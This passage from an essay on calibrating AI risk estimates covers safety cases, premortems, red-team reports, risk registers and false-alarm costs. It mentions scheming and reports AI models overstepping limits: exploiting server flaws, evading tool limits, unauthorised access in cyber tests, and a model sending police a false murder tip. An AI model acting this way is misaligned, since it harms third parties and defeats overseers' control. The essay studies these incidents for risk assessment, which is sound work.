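| Executives ignore the plan | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The ranking is sensible here, but the formula is flawed because it adds probability and impact, so a likely but trivial doubt can outrank a serious one. With effort at 0.6, a doubt that is 80% likely and has no impact scores 1.33, while one that is 30% likely and has an impact of 0.4 scores 1.17. Multiplying probability by impact would reverse the order. Barrett and colleagues notice that probability dominates in their example and recommend checking how much the weights affect the ranking.

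### Doubts that come too late

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without enough of the method. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start designing a system and update it until the system is retired. Most AI safety cases are written after training, to argue that the finished model is safe to release. They compare this with calling an aircraft safe because it didn't crash in tests, rather than because engineers made careful choices throughout its design. They warn that this approach could lead to "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

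They also find that Goemans's template gives evidence for the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. Undercutting defeaters are easiest to miss in such cases, because the assumption they would challenge isn't written down.

This criticism matters for premortems, which people are supposed to hold before they carry out a plan. By the time a developer writes a case for release, it has already chosen the training data and trained the model. A premortem at that stage can still change the safeguards or delay the release, but one held before training could also change what the model learns. Feakins and colleagues support their argument with examples and an illustrative safety case, but they give no data showing that earlier cases lead to more accurate estimates.

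OpenAI has since moved in the direction they recommend. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers can't foresee. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

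### Should a safety case state a number?

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* accuses AI companies of hiding how unsure they are. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, but the views are their own. They reviewed the safety policies five companies had in early 2025 and found that none stated how much remaining risk was acceptable or set out a process for estimating probabilities.

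Collman and colleagues also object to wording that treats test results as facts. Google DeepMind's policy referred to models "reaching" a dangerous level of capability, where they would have written "assessed as reaching". Tests can miss abilities, so a low score shows only the minimum a model can do. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including risks that nobody has identified, even if the figure is a guess.

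Goemans and colleagues take the opposite view. They use the phrase "no unacceptable risk" instead of a numerical limit, which would make the assessment look more rigorous than current methods allow. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also relies on a qualitative judgement. The company doesn't release a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

Both sides have a point, but about different claims. A developer can build a track record of predictions on narrow claims about test scores. The probability that a whole safety case holds also depends on how its parts affect each other and on risks nobody has thought of, so any estimate of it will remain a guess for the foreseeable future. Publishing that guess would still show outsiders what the developer believes. It would also make the charge of unreasonable confidence easier to assess, since Collman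 and colleagues have to infer the companies' confidence from policies that contain no probabilities.

Some people doubt that companies will produce convincing cases for very low risk once models become much more capable. Such a case would have to rule out scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Suppose the acceptable chance of catastrophe is 0.25%, but the best available evidence leaves a 3% chance that the model is scheming and would cause one. The developer would then need further evidence that is about 12 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. Companies would also face commercial pressure not to wait for that evidence, because waiting could put them years behind their competitors.

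If companies are going to continue anyway, an honest estimate of a high risk would be more useful than a strained argument that the risk is low. A premortem is better suited to producing that estimate, since its participants don't have to reach a reassuring conclusion. Outside assessors may help for the same reason. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

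### A trial of premortems in safety cases

Barrett and colleagues recommend premortems without testing them, and none of the work described here compares safety cases written with and without a premortem. A trial could use older models whose cyber abilities are now well known. Researchers would disguise the models and give teams only the test results that were available before release. Each team would write a safety case and give probabilities for specific claims, about half of which later turned out to be false.

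The researchers would randomly assign teams to one of three conditions. Some would hold a premortem, others would spend the same time searching for defeaters without assuming failure, and the rest would write the case as usual. Everyone would state probabilities before and after the exercise, with no chance to fix the model in between.

The main measures would be the Brier score and whether confidence fell more for false claims than for true ones. The researchers should also count how many real defeaters each team found and how many of its objections were mistaken. They would need many teams as well as many claims, because one team's estimates are likely to share the same biases. The most useful comparison would be between the premortem and the plain search for defeaters, because a developer that follows Assurance 2.0 already searches for defeaters.

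## Red-team exercises and risk registers

People in a premortem only imagine a failure, whereas members of a red team try to cause one. When they succeed, engineers can reproduce and fix the fault. The company still has to estimate how likely the system is to be unsafe. If the team reports a serious fault after almost every test, such a report is only weak evidence that the system is unsafe.

### What a finding implies

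Suppose 20% of the systems that a company sends for testing are unsafe, so it starts with 80% confidence that any one of them is safe. The company can use either of two red teams, which both report a serious fault in 95% of unsafe systems. The eager team also reports a serious fault in 60% of safe systems, because it exaggerates minor problems or describes attacks that would never work in practice. The selective team makes such false reports for only 10% of safe systems.

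Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system is unsafe after a report:

P(unsafe | report) = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the probability before the test, h is the share of unsafe systems in which the team reports a serious fault, and f is the same share for safe systems. If the team reports no serious fault, 1 − h replaces h and 1 − f replaces f. The table applies this to 100 systems, 20 of them unsafe.

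| | Eager team | Selective team |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems with a report | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Safe systems with a report | 48 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Chance a system is unsafe after a report | 19/67 = 28% | 19/27 = 70% |
| Chance a system is unsafe after silence | 1/33 = 3% | 1/73 = 1.4% |

A report from the eager team should barely change the company's view of whether the system is safe, but silence from either team is strong evidence of safety, because each misses only one unsafe system in 20. Silence is much weaker evidence when a team misses many unsafe systems. If a hurried team reports faults in half of the unsafe systems and 10% of the safe ones, a system it reports no faults in still has a 12% chance of being unsafe.

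Misreading a red team's reports can be worse than having no red team. A company that ignores both teams and always forecasts 20% gets a Brier score of 0.16. If it updates correctly on the eager team's reports, its score improves to 0.15, and with the selective team's reports it improves to 0.07. But if it treats the eager team's reports as though they came from the selective team, its score worsens to 0.26.

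Imposed pessimism can turn a selective team into an eager one. A manager who tells the team that the system is certainly broken, or who judges testers by how many faults they report, may raise both h and f. Suppose h rises from 95% to 99% and f from 10% to 60%. When the team reports no fault, the chance that the system is unsafe is then 0.6% instead of 1.4%, but when it does report one, the chance is 29% instead of 70%. Jin and Chen found a similar change in GPT-4o, which rejected far more correct programs but caught only a few more bugs when instructed to explain and fix faults.

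A company can estimate these rates by giving the team systems whose condition the company knows. Ten safe systems would usually be enough to tell the two teams apart, since the eager team would report serious faults in about six and the selective team in about one. Estimating h is harder, because a team that catches nine out of ten planted faults may still miss the kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

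The calculation also treats every report as a yes or no, but a good report describes a fault that engineers can try to reproduce. If their checks were perfect, they would discard all 48 of the eager team's false reports and keep the 19 real ones, and the two teams would be equally informative. They would have to check 67 reports instead of 27, which matters if they are already overloaded. An eager team can therefore be useful for finding faults even though the number of its reports is a poor measure of risk.

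### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Red-teamers attack a system because it is their job, whether or not they think it is unsafe. Psychologists have studied a similar arrangement, devil's advocacy. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the results of laboratory experiments on it. He found that people made better decisions after a devil's advocate had criticised a proposal than when they had only an expert's recommendation, which suggests that assigned criticism is better than none.

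Sincere criticism seems to be better still. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown to the others, one known to agree with the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. The sincere dissenter stimulated good solutions more effectively than any of the three. In an earlier study, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly came up with further support for what they already believed.

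Devil's advocacy could make overconfidence worse. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, cites academic studies in which devil's advocacy sometimes increased confidence in the preferred explanation. Perhaps people who have answered a few half-hearted objections feel that they have tested their view. The report also found that American intelligence agencies had greatly increased their use of structured analytic techniques without routinely measuring whether they worked.

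Assigned criticism may be more like authentic dissent when people put more effort into it. *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, describes investors who, after choosing a stock, spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. The interviewee calls the result a clone of authentic dissent. This is an anecdote about one group of investors, but it suggests that ten minutes of role-play is a poor test of assigned criticism.

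Sincerity probably matters less when a critic can demonstrate the problem. If a red team breaks into a test network, the developer can examine the logs without asking whether the testers expected to succeed. For a claim that is hard to test, such as "the model isn't hiding any dangerous abilities", the developer has to rely more on argument, so it would make sense to recruit people who already doubt it. None of these studies of dissent measured calibration, so they can't show whether sincere critics would improve a company's probabilities as well as its decisions.

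### How soon a negative result expires

When a red team finds no problem, that result applies only to the system it tested, and a newer model may succeed where the old one failed. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), shows that this can happen with cyber capabilities within a single model generation. AISI is a British government body that tests advanced models, partly by seeing whether they can break into a "cyber range", a simulated computer network.

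In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it. An assessor could have recorded this as good evidence that AI models couldn't compromise a well-secured network without human help.

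The next two models overturned that conclusion. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

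AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result therefore reflects what the models can do, not how often members of the public could get them to do it.

More attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't have prevented the surprise. Twelve failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 22%, and a hundred would have lowered that limit to about 3%, but both limits apply only to GPT-5.6 Sol. To predict how its successor will perform, an assessor needs a record of how often new models succeed where the previous model failed.

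The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. The newer model therefore solved at least 52, or 27%, of the 192 challenges that the older one had failed. If each new model solved the same share of the remaining challenges, an assessor should be 73% confident that an unsolved challenge will stay unsolved after the next model and 53% confident that it will stay unsolved after the one following. This is a single comparison between two models from one company, so the next step could easily be larger or smaller, but it is still a better basis for discounting confidence than a general feeling that progress is fast.

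OpenAI's own ratings changed just as quickly. It had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below the "Critical" cyber threshold that Astra later met. Findings that a model can do something stay valid longer, because a new model seldom loses a skill its predecessor had. Defences that stopped last year's model therefore need retesting, and any that it broke remain suspect until somebody fixes them.

### From a premortem to a register entry

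A premortem produces remarks such as "the agent did something stupid on a real website". Companies commonly record such risks in a register. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review led from the University of Oxford, say that a register should also document the scope and assumptions, the method that people used to identify the risks, and any changes over time. An entry based on that remark might look like this, with invented figures:

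| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | During testing, an agent submits a form on a real website without permission |
| Period | 1 January to 30 June |
| Likelihood | 15% with current controls, 2% with the planned response |
| Severity | Minor for most websites, serious if an emergency service acts on the form |
| Owner | Head of agent evaluations |
| Response | Block form submissions during tests |
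| Review | Monthly, and before testing each new model |
| Evidence | A search of all test logs after the period ends |
| Origin | Premortem in December |

The premortem identifies the event and perhaps gives some idea of its severity, but it can't give the likelihood because the session began by treating failure as certain. The risk's owner has to get that figure from earlier tests, similar incidents or an explicit guess.

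The entry needs two likelihoods because a premortem describes what could happen if nobody acts. Risk managers call the risk before any response "inherent" and the risk that remains afterwards "residual". If a register contains only the 15% and the event never happens, a reader can't tell whether the team overestimated the risk or the owner prevented the event. The owner can also use the monthly review to remove expired negative test results.

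### Why long lists overstate the total

Now suppose the premortem produces thirty such entries and the team, having little to go on, gives each a 5% chance. Every figure looks modest, but if the entries are independent, the chance that at least one of the events will happen is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

Ten more entries would raise the estimated risk to 87%. A longer meeting can therefore raise the estimate without producing any evidence. The premortems at Savannah River listed 32 risks on average, so thirty entries is realistic.

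The 79% total assumes that the thirty risks are independent. Without that assumption, the total could be anything from 5%, if the events all happen together or not at all, to 100%. Entries in AI registers often share a cause, such as a single weakness in monitoring, which would bring the total below 79%. Even so, most people who casually write "5%" thirty times probably don't realise how high a total they are implying. If they believe the overall risk is 20%, their independent entries should average about 0.7% each. A form whose lowest option is "under 5%" makes it hard to express such low estimates.

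Part of the inflation comes from how people judge probabilities. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (the psychologist whose account of explanation effects came up earlier) proposed an explanation called support theory in 1994. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, and the judged probability of a description A rather than an alternative B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support, or strength of evidence, that a person sees for each description. Spelling out the ways that A could happen tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and makes others more vivid. This is the unpacking effect. If "serious harm" has a support of 1 and "no serious harm" has 4, the judged risk is 20%. If naming three specific harms raises the support for harm to 1.5, the judged risk becomes 27%, although nobody has learned anything new about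 the system.

Tversky and Koehler tested the effect by asking students about causes of death in the United States. Some estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes, and others estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately.

| | Estimate for the whole | Sum of estimates for the parts | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | 73% | 92% |
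| Unnatural causes | 32% | 53% | 8% |

Dividing a category into parts raised the total estimate for both natural and unnatural causes. The increase brought the estimate for natural causes closer to the truth but worsened an already large error for unnatural causes.

Support theory suggests a check on a risk register. A separate group that hasn't seen the register estimates the chance that any serious harm will occur in the period it covers. The team then combines the probabilities of its own entries and compares the result with the group's estimate. If the group's estimate is 20% and the entries imply 79%, at least one of the figures is wrong. The gap doesn't show which, so the team still has to look at how often such events have happened before.

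A team with a long risk register may overestimate the risks on it and neglect the rest. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Others saw a version without several major causes, so their figure for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but they gave only 14%. Adding an entry for "serious harm from something not listed here" would at least make the team estimate that risk.

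Unpacking may also explain why developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate in two experiments that Philip Tetlock described in 2005 and that Artner and colleagues mention. But the intelligence specialists Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson point out that intelligence agencies use scenarios to show policymakers several possible futures, not to predict which will happen. A premortem list is safest when people use it the same way.

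### Risk matrices

Many registers use a risk matrix instead of probabilities. The matrix places each entry in bands such as "low", "medium" and "high" for likelihood and severity, and the combination determines its rating. In an influential 2008 critique, the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that matrices can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. For example, if a likelihood under 10% is low, one from 10% to 50% is medium, and any loss from $1 million to $10 million is moderate, an 11% chance of losing $2 million could be rated above a 9% chance of losing $9 million. The expected loss is $220,000 in the first case and $810,000 in the second.

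| | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 9% (low) | $9 million (moderate) | $810,000 | Low |
| Service failure | 11% (medium) | $1.1 million (moderate) | $121,000 | Medium |

The data leak gets the lower rating, although its expected loss is almost seven times as large. Cox calculated that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than a tenth. Matrices do worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common, as is often true of AI risks. In those cases, they can be worse than choosing at random.

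Defenders reply that a risk matrix helps a group decide which entries to discuss first, that a proper analysis can follow, and that nobody should use the matrix for fine comparisons. That is reasonable, as long as the analysis does follow and somebody also looks at the entries with low ratings.

Another reply is that better design limits the errors. Cox proposed rules for assigning the ratings, and others have recommended logarithmic scales, on which each band might be ten times as wide as the one below. Adding a risk's two scores then approximates multiplying its probability by its loss. Tenfold bands would still rank the data leak below the service failure, because the 10% boundary would separate them, but they would prevent much larger mistakes.

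For calibration, the bigger problem is that likelihoods expressed in words can't be scored. If one owner uses "unlikely" for 2% and another for 20%, no set of outcomes can show whether "unlikely" was right. A matrix also distorts the effect of a premortem. Raising the likelihood of the data leak from 9% to 11% would change its rating, but the service failure would keep the same rating even if its likelihood rose from 11% to 49%. The owner can easily fix both problems by writing a percentage or a range next to the word.

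### What current AI frameworks ask for

According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies express risk as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another suitable format. A company could comply by writing "probability: unlikely, impact: high". The review warns that numerical scores can also mislead, by hiding uncertainty and creating a false sense of precision.

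AI companies' own policies mostly set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra precautions, instead of estimating likelihood and severity. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. A capability threshold provides no comparable figure, because the harm also depends on who uses the model and what protections exist. The European code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements and failing safeguards. This margin is imposed pessimism with stated reasons, but the review finds that companies often leave it out.

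Many developers measure risk relative to a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues point out that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each of five successive models is 10% riskier than the last, a developer can record every increase in its risk register as slight, even though the fifth model is 61% riskier than the original baseline.

The review is more encouraging about identifying risks. Some of the structured methods engineers already use for this resemble a premortem. In a fishbone analysis, for example, people start from an event and work backwards to its possible causes. Published lists of AI risks can reveal gaps in a register, though they may also make it look more complete than it is. Databases of past incidents help too, but many rely on voluntary reports and so overrepresent events that attracted publicity.

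Risk estimation is much less developed. There is little evidence on how well most AI safeguards work in real use, and the review finds that companies rarely explain how they combine separate risks into an overall judgement. By design, the review proposes no solutions. It does note that IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, stresses comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones, which would require a risk register whose predictions can be scored.

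### Scoring a register against events

Some of the necessary outcomes are now public. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models: running commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction on data, and using link-shortening services to evade a limit on a tool. Anthropic says that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

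A hypothetical company had written a register of 20 entries beforehand. Four match these behaviours, and 16 describe events that didn't happen. The table compares three sets of invented likelihoods.

| | Given to the 4 events that happened | Given to the 16 that didn't | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a premortem | 5% | 5% | 0.18 |
| After a uniform shift | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| After a differential shift | 40% | 15% | 0.09 |

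The differential shift improves the score far more than the uniform shift, as with safety claims. A real company would need many more than 20 entries to be confident in such a comparison.

Scoring also requires probabilities, and public warnings seldom include them. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noted that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later said that a separate set of cybersecurity incidents reflected two problems the company had described in earlier publications, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had identified the hazard correctly, but "sometimes" isn't a probability that can be scored, so the warnings don't show whether it had underestimated the risk.

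In one of these incidents, AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. A risk register entry of 5% per run would have been clearly too low, and an entry of 20% would have been about right. The 21% figure applies only to that exercise, under those conditions.

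Whoever scores the register also has to search for the events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 records of model activity found three incidents of unauthorised access. The scan missed some records, which contained a fourth incident from January that came to light only in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. Anyone scoring a register in July would have counted the January incident as not having happened. In the example above, one such overlooked event would change the best score from 0.09 to 0.125.

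The Brier score covers only the events that someone thought to list. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Anthropic acknowledged that they "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). A register with one entry for each forbidden action could have scored well on every entry and still missed the false tip.

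A company should record what share of its incidents matched an existing entry in its risk register. Someone outside the team should decide what counts as a match, without seeing the probabilities the team assigned, because an entry as vague as "the model behaves unexpectedly" would match almost anything. The team could then use the share of incidents that matched nothing to help estimate the risk from events that aren't on the register.

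Scoring an estimate gets harder once the company acts to reduce the risk. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), and Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If no test agent submits another form, that won't show an earlier estimate of 15% was too high. The owner should close the old entry on the date of the change, score it on what had happened by then, and open a new one with a lower likelihood.

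## What false alarms and excess caution cost

A company that delays a safe model because its risk estimate was too high loses some time and money, but if it releases a dangerous one because the estimate was too low, people may die. It therefore seems sensible to overestimate risk, even if the estimates are then badly calibrated. This is the best argument for imposed pessimism, because it would apply even to assessors who weren't overconfident.

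Suppose a disaster would cost a company 50 times as much as the precaution that would prevent it. The company could then take 49 needless precautions for every one it needed and still break even. Weather forecasters seem to reason similarly. The meteorologist Murphy noted in 1991 that they tend to predict severe weather too often, because a missed storm generally seems worse than a false alarm.

### Putting the caution in the threshold

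Decision theory offers another way to allow for unequal stakes. The assessor gives an honest probability, and the decision-maker adjusts the threshold, the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth taking.

Let p be the probability of harm, C the cost of the precaution and L the loss it would avoid. Taking the precaution costs C whatever happens. Going without it costs pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when pL is greater than C, or

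p > C / L

With a cost of 1 and a loss of 50, the threshold is 2%. The company should act even when it is almost 98% sure that nothing will go wrong, so the rule is already very cautious. L includes only the loss that the precaution would avoid, so if the precaution would prevent only half of the damage, L falls to 25 and the threshold rises to 4%.

Suppose an assessor's honest estimate of the risk is 1%. The expected loss is 0.5, so the precaution isn't worth its cost. But the assessor raises the estimate to 3% to be safe, and the company takes the precaution. If it does this 100 times, it spends 100 to avoid an expected loss of 50.

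A reader of "3%" also can't tell whether it is an unpadded 3%, which would justify the precaution, or a padded 1%. An equally cautious manager might triple it again, to 9%, without knowing that it already contains a safety margin. Padding that changes one decision may also change others unintentionally, because companies use the same estimate for several purposes. The costs here are invented, and the loss avoided is 50 in each case.

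| Precaution | Cost | Threshold | Honest 1% | Padded to 3% | Padded again to 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run another test | 0.1 | 0.2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delay the release | 1 | 2% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remove a major feature | 4 | 8% | No | No | Yes |

The Brier score barely penalises this kind of padding. Raising an estimate from 1% to 3% worsens the average score by only 0.0004 if 1% was right. An assessor could triple every small risk and still look well calibrated, so a company with a 2% threshold should check separately how often its "1%" and "3%" risks occur. It would need a record of several hundred claims to tell the two rates apart reliably.

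An assessor whose unpadded estimate is 1% should still allow for the analysis being wrong, but that allowance belongs in the probability. If the assessor is 90% sure that the analysis is sound, and thinks the risk is 1% if it is and 20% if it is flawed, the overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. This happens to be close to the padded figure, but the assessor can explain where the extra 1.9 points came from, so a manager who accepts the explanation has no reason to add them again.

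The rule is less useful when the loss is enormous. If the loss from a catastrophe would be a million times the expense of the precaution, the threshold probability is one in a million, and nobody can show that their estimates are calibrated at that level. The company would be more honest if it required the precaution for every model of that kind instead of looking for a probability that justifies it.

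### When padding might be justified

Padding a risk estimate is easiest to defend when someone else has set the threshold for action too high. For example, a regulator might require extra safeguards only when the risk is above 10%, even though the costs and losses justify them above 2%. An honest estimate of 3% would then lead to no safeguards, whereas padding it to 15% would lead to the right decision.

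Reporting a 3% risk as 15% to get a regulator to act works only as long as the regulator uses the figure for nothing else and doesn't realise it is padded. Once the regulator learns that "15%" tends to mean 3%, it will start discounting such estimates, including honest ones from other companies. The assessor could instead report "3%, which is above the 2% at which we think these safeguards are worthwhile". The regulator may still refuse to act, but the disagreement would at least be about the threshold.

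Raising an estimate because past estimates were too low is recalibration rather than padding. A safety margin is also fine if the assessor states it separately, so that readers can remove it. People may also adjust a probability without meaning to, which may be why the Canadian intelligence analysts were most underconfident about the forecasts that mattered most.

### Do people ignore warnings after false alarms?

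A false alarm can cost more than the needless precaution if it makes people less likely to respond to the next warning. Call this extra cost D. The company now pays C for the precaution, plus D whenever the harm wouldn't have occurred, and the threshold becomes

p > (C + D) / (L + D)

If D is 1, the threshold in the example almost doubles, from 2% to 3.9%. Most of the evidence on how large D might be comes from weather warnings and hospital alarms.

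"Alarm fatigue" can refer to two problems. People may stop trusting a warning system because its earlier warnings were false, which researchers call the cry wolf effect. Or they may get more alerts than they can handle, even if every alert is correct. A siren that goes off by mistake once a year can make people distrust it but can't overload them. Better accuracy should restore trust, but overloaded staff need fewer alerts or more colleagues.

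LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the loss of trust directly. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted cost $5,000 if the temperature fell below freezing, so salting was worth the money when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer advised most of the students when to salt. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how cautious this advice was, and also gave some students the probability of freezing. The analysis covered 354 students.

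| Lowest chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | False alarms, as a share of advice to salt | Frosts missed, out of 18 | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Overcautious advice, which started at a 10% probability, is equivalent to a padded estimate. Students who got it without seeing the probability averaged $1,084, the same as a control group that saw only the temperature forecast. When the groups with and without the probability were combined, students were less likely to follow the overcautious advice than advice that started at 20% or 30%.

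But the cry wolf effect was fairly small. Raising the starting point from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to students' decisions, their trust or how often they followed the advice. Telling them the probability helped much more. Students who could see both the probability and the threshold made better decisions than those who got only a recommendation, which supports separating the two.

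A probability alone may not be enough to guide a decision. In earlier experiments with the same task, people who saw only a probability often failed to salt when the chance of frost was just above the threshold for salting, perhaps because 20% sounds low. An AI risk report that gives a 3% chance of disaster should also state whether 3% is high enough to act on.

The experiment also gives some support to blanket caution. Salting every night would have cost $1,000, less than the average for any group that didn't see the probability. The chance of frost was at or above the threshold on 45 of the 60 nights, so always salting was close to the best policy. When most risks are well above the threshold, always taking the precaution can produce better results than people's judgement.

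### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, which are expensive even if people keep trusting the warnings. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that people spent 234 million hours a year under warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. The warnings then covered whole counties, though a tornado would have missed most of the area.

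Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that false alarms may also lead to deaths. They compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings were false alarms, holding other factors constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

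Simmons and Sutter's data can't show why, because they counted casualties rather than observing whether people took shelter, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that the analysis missed. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), came closer to measuring behaviour by surveying people within a month of a warning. The actual share of false alarms in a county predicted whether people took protective action but not how common they thought false alarms were. If false alarms put people off by destroying their trust, people in counties with more false alarms should have thought they were more common.

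A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), also found no effect on behaviour. In four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. However, about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false, and the average share of false alarms was close to 90%. Many of the counties differed so little that the surveys could have missed a real effect.

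False alarms and missed tornadoes each reduced trust in the National Weather Service in a 2015 study by Ripberger and colleagues, which Trainor and Lim both cite. People with less trust were less inclined to respond to a future warning. Forecasters who issue fewer warnings to protect their credibility may therefore lose it by missing tornadoes.

Simmons and Sutter's most useful result for AI assessors is that false alarms and the length of advance warning had about equal effects on casualties. They concluded that the weather service couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms. Forecasters have since tried the second approach. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that their skill hadn't changed but that they had adopted "a higher threshold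 for warning". Issuing more or fewer warnings is a uniform shift, so forecasters would have to distinguish better between storms to reduce both false alarms and missed tornadoes.

### Alarms in hospitals

Hospital monitors provide much more data, because they sound thousands of times for every real emergency. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Only 13% of alarms in intensive care and 1% on an ordinary ward were actionable. Nurses outside the room took longer to respond if the same patient's monitor had recently produced many non-actionable alarms.

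| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The study was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients, so these figures are weaker evidence of alarm fatigue than they look. Bonafide's group then ran a larger study of 38 nurses and 100 patients that did adjust for them. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, and the number of recent non-actionable alarms no longer affected response times. The first result may therefore have come from another difference, such as how busy the nurses were.

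Nurses in the larger study also seemed to judge which alarms mattered. They responded to alarms for a potentially fatal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They were about twice as fast if the patient had already had an alarm that needed treatment. Although more than 99% of the alarms required no action, the nurses kept paying attention and used other information to make up for how poorly the monitors distinguished events that needed action from those that didn't.

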